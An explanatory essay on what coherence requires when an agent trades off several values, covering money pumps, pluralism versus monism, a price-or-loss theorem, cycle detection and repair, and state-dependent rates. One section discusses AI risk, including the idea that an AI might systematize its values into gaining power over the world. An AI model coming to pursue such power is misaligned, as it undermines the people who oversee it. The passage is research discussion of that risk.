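# What coherence requires of trade-offs between several values

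## What it means for an agent with several values to be coherent

In decision theory, coherence is a condition on how an agent's preferences fit together. An agent is anything that makes choices, and most agents of interest care about more than one thing. A job applicant wants both pay and prestige, a hospital wants to save both the young and the old, and an AI assistant may have to balance obedience against kindness. Such an agent must sometimes take less of one good to get more of another, and its choices then imply a rate of exchange between the two. On a modest view of rationality, these rates need only be consistent with one another, while a more ambitious view requires them all to derive from a single basic value.

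An agent *prefers* one outcome to another if it would choose that outcome when it could have either. Its *trade-off rate* between two values is the most of one that it will give up for one more unit of the other, as its choices show. For example, someone who will give up at most two apples for an orange has a trade-off rate of two apples per orange. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The function need not exist in the agent's mind, because an observer can write one down for an agent that has never thought about its choices in numbers.

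### Going round in a circle

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticises circular preferences using the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before she takes a bite, the waiter offers to swap the pineapple for onion for free, and she accepts because she likes onion better. He then offers to swap the onion for mushroom, also for free, and she accepts again. She ends up with mushroom pizza after all and has lost a penny.

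She considered every swap an improvement. Together the swaps form a *cycle*, a series of exchanges, each acceptable to the agent, that returns to its starting point with a gain or a loss. Her choices were also *dominated*, meaning worse than another available option in some respect she cares about and better in none. She could have refused every offer and kept both the slice and the penny. No utility function can describe her preferences, because the number it assigned to onion would have to be higher than itself. If the waiter notices this and repeats the offers, the cycle becomes a *money pump*, a cycle that someone else uses to take resources from the agent repeatedly.

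The pizza case involves only one value, taste. Cycles come about more naturally when there are two. According to Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), the money-pump argument first appeared in a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a man choosing between academic jobs. Johan Gustafsson retells the story at the start of his 2022 book, *Money-Pump Arguments*. The candidate can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He chooses between neighbouring ranks by prestige, because $500 is a small sum to give up for it, but between the top and bottom ranks by pay, because $1,000 is too much. So he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each of three changes of contract, so he pays $60 and ends up with the offer he started with. There is nothing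 wrong with wanting pay, prestige or both. His preferences form a cycle because he values each step in rank at more than $500 when he takes the steps singly, but values two steps together at less than $1,000.

If the diner knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards. She sees that accepting the onion would lead her to pay for the mushroom, so she takes the pineapple and stops. Gustafsson concedes that this defeats the standard pump, and he thinks a pump proves nothing unless the victim knows the whole set-up beforehand. But he shows that a different order of offers still gets a penny from her. The waiter announces that she may pay a penny now to keep her mushroom slice, which ends the offers. If she declines, he will offer onion, and taking it also ends the offers. If she declines that too, he will offer pineapple, free. At the last stage she would take pineapple over mushroom.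 At the middle stage, then, she is really choosing between onion and pineapple, and she would take the onion. So at the first stage she is really choosing between onion and paying a penny to keep the mushroom, and she pays if she prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny's worth. Looking ahead leads her to pay, although she could have kept the slice for nothing by declining every offer.

The argument assumes that she decides at each stage by her preferences over what is still on offer, and that she cannot resolve at the outset to refuse everything and stick to it. Some decision theorists reject that assumption, and Gustafsson defends it at length.

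### The minimal claim

Coherence does not determine which topping the diner should like. She can rank three toppings in six ways, or more if she allows ties, and any of these rankings would save her penny. Coherence also allows different rates of exchange between values. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who would let five 70-year-olds die to save one 10-year-old. Another administrator might count every life equally. Both can be coherent, because counting lives equally is a substantive moral view that coherence does not require.

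The minimal claim is that an agent with several values is coherent when its trade-off rates are *consistent*, meaning that one utility function could yield them all. This condition rules out cycles. It leaves open which values the agent has, how much weight each carries, and whether the rates are *constant*, that is, the same whatever the agent already has. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his stories are intuitive arguments, not proofs, but for the simplest case, exchange at fixed rates, a short proof shows that rates without cycles can always be written as prices. The claim covers only options that the agent ranks, and some agents leave some pairs unranked.

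How much the claim excludes depends on what counts as an outcome. If "a mushroom slice" and "a mushroom slice after turning down onion" are different outcomes, then the diner never returned to her starting point, and there was no cycle. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes the general point, which she credits to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have a utility function that ranks exactly that history highest. Gustafsson avoids this result by counting two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. That is a reasonable rule, but it relies on a judgement about what it makes sense to care about, so even the minimal claim has a little more substance than its formal statement suggests.

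### The stronger reading

Many moral philosophers have wanted much more than consistency. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, spells out what they wanted. He counts a moral theory, meaning a set of principles that guide and justify action, as coherent if it meets three conditions. It must be *consistent*, so that its principles never give conflicting instructions. It must be *connected*, so that a path of justification links each principle to all the others. And it must be *complete*, so that it has an answer to every moral question that counts as legitimate under the theory.

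From these he infers that a coherent theory must be "effectively monistic", with only one first principle. Suppose it had two, say "keep promises" and "relieve suffering". They could conflict, so the theory needs a rule of priority. If the rule ranks them without giving a reason, no justification connects them and connectedness fails. If it explains why one outranks the other, the rule itself becomes the first principle. If the two apply in different conditions and so never conflict, he says they amount to a single principle with an "and" in the middle. Having a single principle does not guarantee coherence either, since someone who has made two promises that cannot both be kept cannot follow "always keep your promises".

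Suppose an agent always treats two apples as worth one orange but can give no reason for those weights. It meets the minimal requirement that its preferences contain no cycles. It fails Sayre-McCord's connectedness condition, because its weights are a priority rule without a justification. So anyone who moves from "no cycles" to "one basic value" has added a demand for reasons behind the weights. The demand is not silly, and John Rawls thought a view of justice that cannot explain its weights was "but half a conception". But it is a different demand from avoiding cycles, and failing to meet it does not expose an agent to losing money through a series of trades.

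Sayre-McCord himself requires only consistency of the theories that people have and use, and keeps coherence "at most" as an ideal to aim at. He assumes that any moral theory we work out will fall short of the fully correct one. He also argues that two different coherent theories of the same subject must disagree somewhere, because each answers every question and the answers, or the reasons for them, differ. So if the correct theory is coherent, any coherent theory we devise contradicts it. A consistent but unfinished theory need not, since it leaves some questions open. He compares this to the time when physicists had evidence for both the wave and the particle theories of light. Requiring coherence would have made them adopt one and stick to it, while requiring only consistency would have let them keep both, within limits.

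His argument assumes that there is a correct answer, which our theories could get wrong. He thinks this is a modest assumption for morality. It is plainly false for pizza toppings, so the argument does not apply to the diner. It does not need to, because nobody has shown that she must connect her tastes by a path of justification.

Patricia Marino goes further than he does. In *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* she argues that the usual notion of coherence is biased against anyone with several principles, because it already includes the norm that principles be few and simple. She keeps a thinner notion, "case consistency", which requires a person's judgements to follow the morally relevant similarities and differences between cases. Elsewhere, Marino (2018) writes that coherence in this sense requires principled compromises between conflicting values but does not require moving towards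 a single-principle theory. Case consistency is close to the minimal claim but not identical to it. Someone who trades liberty for safety at one rate on Monday and another on Tuesday, when nothing relevant has changed, violates both.

### One scale and many values

The minimal claim may still seem to imply that an agent has only one value. If one utility function covers everything the agent wants, utility might seem to be the one thing it really wants.

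Elinor Mason sets out three distinct ideas in *Value Pluralism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006, revised 2023). *Value monism* is the view that there is only one ultimate value, such as pleasure, and that friendship or knowledge matter for what they contribute to it. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several ultimate values, which do not reduce to one another or to anything else. *Comparability* is the separate question of whether options can be ranked at all. Ruth Chang calls options incommensurable when they lack a common unit for precise comparison, and incomparable when no relation such as "better than" or "as good as" holds between them. Nobody has a unit for measuring novels, yet many pairs of novels are easy to rank. Bernard Williams saw no basis for assuming that we can weigh two considerations only in terms of some third thing they share.

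The choice of unit does not affect which trades an agent makes. Suppose an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum ½. Measured in oranges, the apple is worth ½, the orange 1 and the plum ¼, and the agent makes the same trades. Doubling every number doesn't change the trades either. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent could measure the value of everything in the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds, if it valued that experience.

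The unit need not be something the agent wants. Suppose Robert now cares about every life equally and not at all about money, and has $100 million to spend. He chooses from a long list of purchases, such as a $100,000 dialysis machine that will save three lives and a $1 million liver transplant that will save one. If he saves as many lives as he can, an observer can find a price per life that fits all his choices, setting aside items too big for what is left of his budget. For example, he might buy everything that costs under $500,000 per life saved and refuse everything that costs over $600,000. If the list has nothing in between, $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well, so he need not have any particular figure in mind. Dollars measure his trade-offs because a dollar spent on one patient can't be spent on another.

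Philosophers have run into difficulty when they have wanted the scale to do more than record which choices fit together. James Griffin held that there can be a "super-scale" without a super-value. On his view, we rank things by their nature and derive quantities from the ranking, and the ultimate scale is worth to one's life. Mason objects that this looks very like a super-value, and that if it isn't one, it is hard to see what it is. She also thinks we can't simply stipulate the proportions between values, as a martini just is so much gin to so much vermouth, because a stipulation explains nothing. The objection has force against someone who wants the scale to show why a choice was right, but not against someone who uses a utility function only as such a record.

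Ranking things on one scale also does not make them interchangeable. Williams and Michael Stocker argue that one can choose correctly and still reasonably regret the option one gave up, which would be odd if the better option simply contained more of the same good. Thomas Hurka replies that a monist can have regrets too. If she gives ten units of pleasure to one person rather than five to another, she can regret that the second person went without. Mason concludes that this explains regret but not moral regret, since for this monist only the total counts morally. The dispute is unsettled, but on either view a coherent agent can trade off its values at consistent rates and still lose something real when it does.

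### Why this matters for advanced AI

Suppose that training, or AI systems' own efforts to correct themselves, pushes them towards greater coherence. If coherence required a single basic value, they would also be pushed towards a single goal, and many people who worry about AI fear a powerful system with a single simple goal.

*Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. People do this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians. An AI that had learned curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might come to treat all three as special cases of gaining power over the world. In Ngo's account, simplicity drives the process, and the training of neural networks tends to favour simplicity. What he calls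 conservatism, the tendency to keep the values one already has, works against it, so he doubts that an AI would go all the way to some absurdly simple goal. He also points out that people hardly ever feel the urge to systematise their taste in food.

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, expects coherence itself to have a milder effect. An agent will fix its preferences only if it can detect the fault, stands to lose enough from it, cares about the loss, and can change itself. She adds that the pressure to do so may often be too weak to matter. Where the pressure does work, she expects the agent to end up much as it began, with less conflict. If a creature is indifferent to giving anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on twelve and still care about both colours. Both accounts are conjectures that don't rest on experiments. But if the minimal claim is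 right, Grace's example fairly shows what avoiding cycles involves, and a collapse into one goal would need some further cause, such as the bias towards simplicity that Ngo describes.

Judging a particular agent then means answering these questions, best taken in this order:

1. Do its trade-off rates contain a cycle, and if they do, how can it remove the cycle without throwing away a value?
2. If a rate shifts as the agent acquires more of something, is that a fault?
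3. What if the rate shifts with the circumstances, or merely with the way someone words the choice?
4. What should the agent do when it has no exact rate at all?
5. How can anyone measure the rates of a real system, such as a language model, and how consistent do they turn out to be?
6. If the rates are consistent and fixed, what happens when the agent pursues them with great power?

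## Finding and repairing cycles in trade-off rates

To check an agent for cycles, one can list the trades it has accepted and look for a single set of exchange rates that would explain them all. Yudkowsky does this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have 3 more apples and as many oranges, so her choices were dominated.

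No single exchange rate between apples and oranges explains all three trades. When she gave 8 apples for 2 oranges, she treated an orange as worth at least 4 apples. When she sold one orange for 2 apples and the other for 3, she treated an orange as worth at most 2. Each trade looks reasonable alone, and both sales make sense if an orange is worth 2 apples or less, but the purchase does not. Together, the trades left her with 3 fewer apples and no additional oranges.

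### The price of a life

The loss is harder to see in the hospital case, where nobody trades in a circle. Suppose Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. He spends $800,000 on a treatment that saves one life, and turns down four other treatments that would each save one life for $200,000. He could have saved three more people with the same money. He may never notice, because nobody has cheated him and his hospital did save someone.

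Whenever the administrator pays more to save one life than it would have cost to save another that he refused, he can move the money and save more people. Yudkowsky had described a similar administrator in a 2016 talk. *AI Alignment*, from his employer, the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an abridged transcript of the talk. That administrator has $1.2 million, and the options include $500,000 to maintain a scanner, $400,000 for an anaesthetic monitor, $20,000 for surgical tools and $1 million for a sick child's liver transplant. Yudkowsky said that if no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, there must be some figure X such that the administrator funded everything that cost less than $X per life and nothing that cost more.

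This is not quite true, and Yudkowsky adds the exceptions in the later essay. Some options cost more than the whole budget. Robert has $100 million, so he can't buy one that would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, although that is only $2,000 per life. Others cost more than he has left. With $4 million remaining, he has to pass up saving 15 lives for $5 million and may instead save 8 lives for $4 million, at a higher cost per life. Yudkowsky points out that Robert still buys the best options he can afford, as an agent with a consistent price would.

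Indivisible options can even make it impossible to fit a single price per life to the best plan. Suppose Robert has $1.2 million and three programmes to choose from: one saves 4 lives for $1 million, another saves 3 for $600,000, and another saves 2 for $600,000. His best plan is to fund the two smaller programmes and save 5 people. He then pays $300,000 a life in one programme while refusing lives at $250,000 in the million-dollar one, although no other plan would save more people. If he can fund part of a programme, a single price fits again. He would spend $600,000 on saving 3 lives, put the other $600,000 into three-fifths of the million-dollar programme, and save the equivalent of 5.4 lives.

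The price per life also depends on the budget. With twice the money, Robert would work further down his list and pay more for the last life he saved, though no life would matter more than before. In a dialogue in Minding Our Way's *The value of a life*, one speaker infers from the going rate that a life is worth about a thousand film tickets, and the other protests that it is worth much more. The protest is fair if "worth" means how much a life matters, because the going rate depends just as much on how much money there is to spend.

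### Prices or a loss

One theorem covers both Alice and Robert. Suppose an agent accepts every trade on a finite list, and will make any of them as many times as anyone likes and in any fraction. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are positive prices, one for each good, at which no trade on the list is a loss.
- Some combination of the trades leaves the agent with less of at least one good and more of none.

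If an agent's trades can never add up to a pure loss, an observer can always find prices that fit them. Mathematicians call results of this form theorems of the alternative, and this one is a variant of a lemma Gyula Farkas published in 1902.

The two statements can't both be true. If no single trade loses value at some set of positive prices, no combination of the trades loses value at those prices. But an agent that ends up with less of one good and more of none has lost value at any positive prices.

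It is harder to show that one of them must be true. With two goods, we can see why on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the change in apples, the vertical axis shows the change in oranges, and each trade is an arrow from the centre. When Alice buys 2 oranges for 8 apples, the arrow points 8 to the left and 2 up. By repeating, splitting and combining its trades, an agent can reach every point in the wedge that its arrows span. The pure losses, with less of one fruit and no more of the other, fill the lower left quarter of the graph. If the wedge and that quarter meet only at the centre, we can draw a straight line through the centre with every pure loss strictly on one side and no part of the wedge on that side. This line must slope downwards, and its slope gives the price of one fruit in terms of the other.

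For any number of goods, write a trade as a list of changes, t, and the prices as a list, p. The trade's value is p·t, the sum of each change times its price. Let K be the set of all combinations of the trades, and L the set of pure losses that add up to exactly one unit. Both sets are convex, meaning each contains the line segment between any two of its points. K also contains its boundary, because the list of trades is finite. If no combination is a pure loss, K and L have no point in common. A standard result about convex sets then gives prices p and a number c such that p·t is above c for every t in K and below c for every t in L.

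Making no trade belongs to K and has value 0, so c is negative. No combination in K can have a negative value, since repeating it often enough would take the value below c. Losing one unit of a single good belongs to L, so minus the price of that good is below c. Since c is negative, the price is positive.

Alice's trades, written as (apples, oranges), are (−8, +2), (+2, −1) and (+3, −1). They add up to (−3, 0), which is a pure loss, so by the theorem no prices exist. Someone who kept trading with her on these terms could take her oranges too. If she buys two oranges for 8 apples three times and sells one orange for 3 apples eight times, she ends up with two fewer oranges and the same number of apples.

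The theorem applies to Robert if we count each shift of money as a trade. Suppose he now values children more than old people. In one place he moves $100,000 from saving 8 old people to saving 2 children, and in another he gives up 1 child to save 2 old people. If he makes the first trade once and the second twice, he saves no extra children and loses 4 old people overall. To avoid this, he needs to use the same rate between the young and the old everywhere.

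The result depends on three assumptions. The agent must want more of every good. If Alice's apples were about to rot, she might be happy to end up with 3 fewer. The rates at which the agent will trade must not depend on what it already holds, though real agents' rates often do. And it must not learn anything relevant between trades. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, someone pays to exchange a circus ticket for an opera ticket, then reasonably pays to change back when she hears that her favourite singer is ill.

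The trades must also be repeatable, because a loss may appear only when they combine in the right proportions, like the three purchases and eight sales that left Alice 2 oranges short. An agent that will make each trade only once may be safe. The list of trades must also be finite. An agent that would give up any number of apples for one orange accepts a trade of 1 apple for an orange, a trade of 2 apples, a trade of 3, and so on without end. It never suffers a pure loss, since it always gains oranges, but no finite number of apples per orange is high enough to explain all its trades. An agent that gives one value absolute priority over another trades this way.

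Finally, the theorem is about trades that the agent accepts. Refusals are also evidence of its trade-off rates, but only if it refuses because it prefers what it already has. Yudkowsky imagines that Alice would give 4 strawberries for a plum but would not give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Both choices make sense if a strawberry is worth 0.1 apples, a plum 0.5 and an orange 2. She then accepts a trade that gives her 0.5 apples' worth of fruit for 0.4, and refuses one that would give her 3 for 4. If she refused because she could not rank the two bundles, her refusal would not be evidence of her trade-off rates.

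### Multiplying round the loop

When an agent has exact rates, multiplying the rates around a loop is a quicker test for cycles. A loop is any series of exchanges that returns to the value it started from. If the product is 1, the agent ends with exactly what it had. Otherwise, the loop is a cycle, and someone who runs it in the losing direction can take value from the agent. The rates are consistent when the product around every loop is 1.

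Ten values have 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairwise rates. In a consistent table, once the agent has set the nine rates between one value, such as money, and the others, the remaining 36 follow by division. As far as coherence goes, the agent can set those nine however it likes. To check the whole table, it only has to multiply the rates around each of the 36 three-way loops that pass through money. If every product is 1, the product around every other loop is 1 too.

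Agents often have two rates for the same pair, one for buying and one for selling. If someone will give at most 10 blue balls for a red one and won't sell a red one for fewer than 15, the gap loses him nothing; he just trades less. The test for such an agent is whether any loop of trades he would accept leaves him with less than he started with. Checking three-way loops is no longer enough, because they can all break even while a loop of four values loses. Ten values have over a million loops, counting each direction separately.

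Logarithms make the search manageable because they turn multiplication into addition. The trade-off rates can be drawn as a map with a town for each value and a one-way road from every town to every other. The length of the road from A to B is the logarithm of the least B that the agent will accept for one A. The rates around a losing loop have a product below 1, so their logarithms add up to a negative number, and the loop is a round trip of negative length.

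The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths on such maps, also finds negative round trips. It starts with 0 beside every town. It then goes through all the roads, and wherever the number at the start of a road plus the road's length is less than the number at its end, it replaces the number at the end with that sum. It repeats this pass, and with ten towns, the tenth pass changes nothing unless there is a negative round trip, in which case some numbers never stop falling. Ten passes over 90 roads take 900 steps, far fewer than a million. If the numbers settle, reversing the sign of each one and undoing the logarithm gives prices at which no accepted trade is a loss. So either such prices exist or some round of trades makes a loss, which is the earlier result for trades that involve only two goods at a time.

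### Repairing a cycle

Suppose an agent treats 1 A as equal to 2 B, 1 B as equal to 3 C, and 1 C as equal to ¼ A. Multiplying the rates around the loop gives 2 × 3 × ¼ = 1.5, so the agent turns 1 A into 1.5 A. A trading partner will choose the other direction, in which the agent trades 1 A for 4 C, the 4 C for 1⅓ B, and the 1⅓ B for ⅔ A. After five rounds the agent has about 13% of what it started with. The natural logarithms of the forward rates are 0.693, 1.099 and −1.386, which add up to 0.405, so those of the reverse rates add up to −0.405.

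The agent has to change at least one rate. If it has no reason to trust one rate more than another, it can spread the error evenly by dividing each by the cube root of 1.5, about 1.145. The new rates are 1.747, 2.621 and 0.218, each about 13% lower, and they multiply to 1. Or it can keep two rates and change only the third.

| Repair | 1 A = | 1 B = | 1 C = | Worth in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the error evenly | 1.747 B | 2.621 C | 0.218 A | A 4.58, B 2.62 |
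| Change only A against B | 1.333 B | 3 C | 0.25 A | A 4, B 3 |
| Change only B against C | 2 B | 2 C | 0.25 A | A 4, B 2 |
| Change only C against A | 2 B | 3 C | 0.167 A | A 6, B 3 |

All four are equally coherent, but they lead to different choices. An agent that settles on 6 C for an A will accept trades that it would refuse at 4. With three values, coherence allows any two positive rates, which then fix the third, even if they are nothing like the agent's original judgements. Staying close to those judgements is therefore a further requirement, though a natural one. An agent may also trust some rates more than others. If it has swapped A for B hundreds of times but has only guessed what C is worth, it can keep 1 A = 2 B and split the error between the other two rates, which become 2.449 and 0.204.

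Even spreading also works for larger tables. For each value, take its rates against all the values, including a rate of 1 against itself, and find their geometric mean (multiply n numbers together and take the nth root). In the example, A's rates are 1, 2 and 4, with a geometric mean of 2. The mean is 1.145 for B and 0.437 for C. Dividing 2 by 1.145 gives the repaired rate between A and B, which is again 1.747. The rates calculated from these means are as close as possible to the old ones if closeness is measured by the sum of the squared changes in their logarithms. On another measure, a different repair would be closest. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous writer, used seven criteria to compare two methods for making inconsistent preferences consistent, and found that two of the criteria were incompatible, so no method could satisfy all seven.

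The agent could also remove the cycle by ceasing to care about C, which would leave only the rate between A and B. But this is a much bigger change than moving three rates by 13%, because the agent would now give up any amount of C for the smallest gain in A. It might also have to drop more than one value. If every three-way loop among ten values is inconsistent, the agent would have to drop eight of them. Adjusting the rates always works, because any set of positive prices produces consistent rates, so an agent never has to drop a value to become coherent.

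Someone might still prefer the repair with the tidiest numbers, in which A, B and C are worth 4, 2 and 1, or might want to drop C because two values are simpler than three. Either preference needs its own argument. Carlsmith compares moral philosophy to curve-fitting, which means drawing a smooth line through scattered data. Philosophers look for general principles that match people's judgements about particular cases, and they trade the simplicity of the principles against the closeness of the match. Scientists have a reason to favour simpler curves, because simpler models tend to be better guides to the truth. But some people think there is no moral truth to find, and on their behalf Carlsmith asks, "Why would we import map-making norms into a domain with no territory?" He argues in a companion essay that they do have reasons to be systematic, but he doesn't think a bare liking for tidy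 principles is enough.

The same question arises for the three rates. If they are rough measurements of values the agent already has, smoothing them may bring it closer to what it really values. If the rates are all there is to its values, smoothing them replaces those values with different ones.

### What inconsistency costs in practice

An inconsistent agent can lose by its trades, but how often real agents do is a separate question, and most of the evidence is about people. For *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched 107 articles for people who had become money pumps and found none. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on decision-making for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The researchers who replied suggested 10 studies, and Arkes and his colleagues thought only one was worth a closer look.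 In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke a basic rule of probability, but nobody tested whether they would keep doing so once someone took advantage of it.

The best evidence of such cycles comes from preference reversals. A person chooses lottery ticket A, which offers a good chance of a modest prize, over ticket B, which offers a small chance of a large one. But the lowest price at which she says she would sell each is $3 for A and $5 for B. Her rates between dollars, A and B therefore form a cycle. Suppose she starts with $2. A trader can sell her B for $5, which puts her $3 in debt, then swap B for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3. She ends up with no ticket and has lost her $2.

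Arkes and colleagues searched for articles on the subject and found 1,036, of which only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In each of the four, the experimenters made trades with people that exploited their reversals, and people learned. In an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, a third of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds and was below 5% after nine. Chu and Chu counted 55 reversals in one group before the trading began and 1 after three transactions. Cherry and Shogren found that reversals disappeared in all but 2 of their 54 participants. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found no fall in the number of reversals, which was already low, but the average cost of each fell by 39%.

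These results support the idea that losses push agents towards coherence, at least when the losses are obvious. The evidence is mixed when nobody exploits the reversals. Several studies found that reversals became rarer with repeated markets or real money, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden used real money over six rounds and saw no decline. Robert saves three fewer lives than he could because he never compares two items in his budget, and he won't learn from this because he won't see the lives he failed to save. An agent could keep that kind of inconsistency for a long time, and a search for money pumps would miss it.

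Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it does none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have tested for it, found none and not published. But they also cite cases in which coherence did not help. Among 125 academics, mostly economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening had zero correlation with the accuracy of those beliefs, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate ones. In another study, with more than 800 participants, people whose choices broke the standard rules for decisions about time and risk earned more on average than people who followed them. These studies are about consistency of belief and of choice over time, so they bear only loosely on trade-off rates, but they count against assuming that more coherent agents are more successful.

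In a mathematical model by Houston, McNamara and Steer, an animal in winter must avoid both starvation and predators, and it can feed at places that differ in food and danger. When its energy reserves are in a certain range, it survives best by choosing place B over A, C over B, and A over C. This shows that a cycle among the places can be good for the animal, and Arkes and colleagues conclude that coherence cannot be a universal standard for rational behaviour. But the animal maximises its chance of survival in all three choices, so a place must be worth different amounts depending on the alternative. The cycle disappears if we describe the outcomes by the animal's chance of survival.

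Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways inconsistency in AI systems might be corrected. The system may notice its waste and change. The people or processes that produce it may make it more coherent to help it succeed. Or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. Her example is a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership provided. The bot treated the extra access as worth at least $2 when it bought it and at most $1 when it gave it up.

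Since any behaviour fits some utility function, an observer could say that the bot likes agreeing to things. Grace replies that this excuse makes no difference to the bot if it is false. If the bot wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently, then it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace expects the repair to be modest, as it is for the creature in her example, which wavers between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. Buying a red ball at 15 and selling it at 10 is a loop with an error factor of 1.5, the same as the loop through A, B and C. Spreading the error evenly gives a rate of 12.2, close to the twelve she guessed. After the repair the creature would waste less and so pursue both colours more effectively, which is why Grace thinks pressure towards coherence pushes AI systems at least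 weakly towards being dangerous. That pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that computers have quickly done other things that took humans that long.

Carlsmith doubts that people have much to gain by repairing their cycles. Someone with circular preferences could estimate what they cost her, find that it is very little, and decide she would do better to practise public speaking. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she also has to act against a preference she really has, whichever option she settles on, and the prospect of saving a dollar doesn't help her choose which preference to give up. The agent with three numerical rates has an easier repair, because it can move each rate by 13% without reversing any of them. A person who has only rankings, with no sense of how strong her preferences are, can't make small adjustments like these.

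Carlsmith also gives a reason to avoid cycles that doesn't depend on losing money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples, and must choose between two coin flips, one for apples or pears and the other for oranges or grapes. The first flip seems better because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the second also seems better because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. Her preferences therefore favor each flip over the other, even if she never pays to trade around the cycle. Carlsmith has since said that he worded the general principle behind this example wrongly, though he kept the example as an illustration.

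## Trade-off rates that change with what the agent already has

Most agents' trade-off rates depend on how much they already have. Someone with a full fruit bowl gives up an apple more readily than someone with one apple left. The theorem about prices and losses assumed instead that an agent trades at the same rates whatever it has. Without that assumption, a change in rates need not be a fault, but it is harder to tell whether the rates are consistent.

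Economists call the trade-off rate for a very small exchange, at given holdings, the *marginal rate of substitution*. Suppose an agent has the utility function U = √a + √b. Utility rises at a rate of 1/(2√a) as a increases and 1/(2√b) as b increases, so at the margin one b is worth √(a/b) units of a. The agent's utility function stays the same, but one b is worth 2 a when it holds 100 a and 25 b, and half an a when it holds 25 a and 100 b.

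These figures hold exactly only for tiny trades. At (100, 25) the agent would give up at most 1.97 a for one b, and at most 19 a for 11 b, or 1.73 a per b. The rate falls because each additional b adds less utility than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns, and each a the agent gives up reduces its utility by more than the last.

The agent may give nearly 2 a for a b and later give up a b for little more than half an a, because its holdings have changed between the two trades. Alice lost 3 apples through trades like these, but nobody can pump this agent. Every trade it accepts leaves U at least as high as before, and ending up with less of one good and no more of the other would lower U. For example, U is 15 at both (100, 25) and (25, 100), so the agent would give at most 75 a for the 75 b that take it from the first to the second, and at most 75 b to get the 75 a back.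 The same argument protects any agent whose rates all come from one utility function that rises with each good. Constant rates are a special case, in which the utility function is a weighted sum such as a + 2b.

### Losing value at consistent rates

With three values, an agent can be unsafe even if its rates pass the loop test from the previous section at every level of holdings. Suppose one unit of x is worth as many units of z as the agent has units of y, and one unit of y is always worth one unit of z. Dividing these rates gives the rate between x and y, so the rates multiply to 1 around the loop at any given holdings. The agent starts with no x, 3 y and 10 z, and makes the trades in the middle column of the table.

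| Trade | One y is worth 1 z | One y is worth 1 + x of z |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 x, 3 y, 10 z | 0 x, 3 y, 10 z |
| Buys an x for 3 z | 1 x, 3 y, 7 z | 1 x, 3 y, 7 z |
| Sells 2 y | 1 x, 1 y, 9 z | 1 x, 1 y, 11 z |
| Sells the x for 1 z | 0 x, 1 y, 10 z | 0 x, 1 y, 12 z |
| Buys back 2 y for 2 z | 0 x, 3 y, 8 z | 0 x, 3 y, 10 z |

The agent in the middle column has lost 2 z, although each trade was fair by the agent's own rates at the time. If its trading partner added 0.4 z to the agent's side of each trade, all four would look like improvements to the agent, but it would still end up 0.4 z short.

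The agent in the right-hand column differs only in that it values each y at 1 + x units of z, so a y is worth more to it when it has more x. It sells its 2 y for 4 z and breaks even. Its trade-off rates come from the utility function xy + y + z, which equals 13 at every stage.

The first agent values x more when it has more y, but does not value y more when it has more x. This is like finding a printer more useful when you have more ink, but finding ink no more useful when you have a printer. If two things are worth more together, having more of either one must make the other more valuable.

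### Integrability

Economists call the general condition *integrability*. Measure the worth of x and of y in units of z. Let the agent buy a little y, paying in z at its own rate, and note how much the worth of x changes. Then let it start again from the same holdings, buy a little x instead, and note how much the worth of y changes. The two changes, each per unit bought, must be equal, and this must be true at every level of holdings. If p is the worth of x and q the worth of y, the condition is

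∂p/∂y − q·∂p/∂z = ∂q/∂x − p·∂q/∂z.

∂p/∂y is how fast p rises as y increases while the other holdings stay fixed. The terms multiplied by q and p account for the z that the agent gives up. In the example, neither p nor q depends on z, so those terms are zero. The first agent has p = y and q = 1, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The second has q = 1 + x, so both sides are 1.

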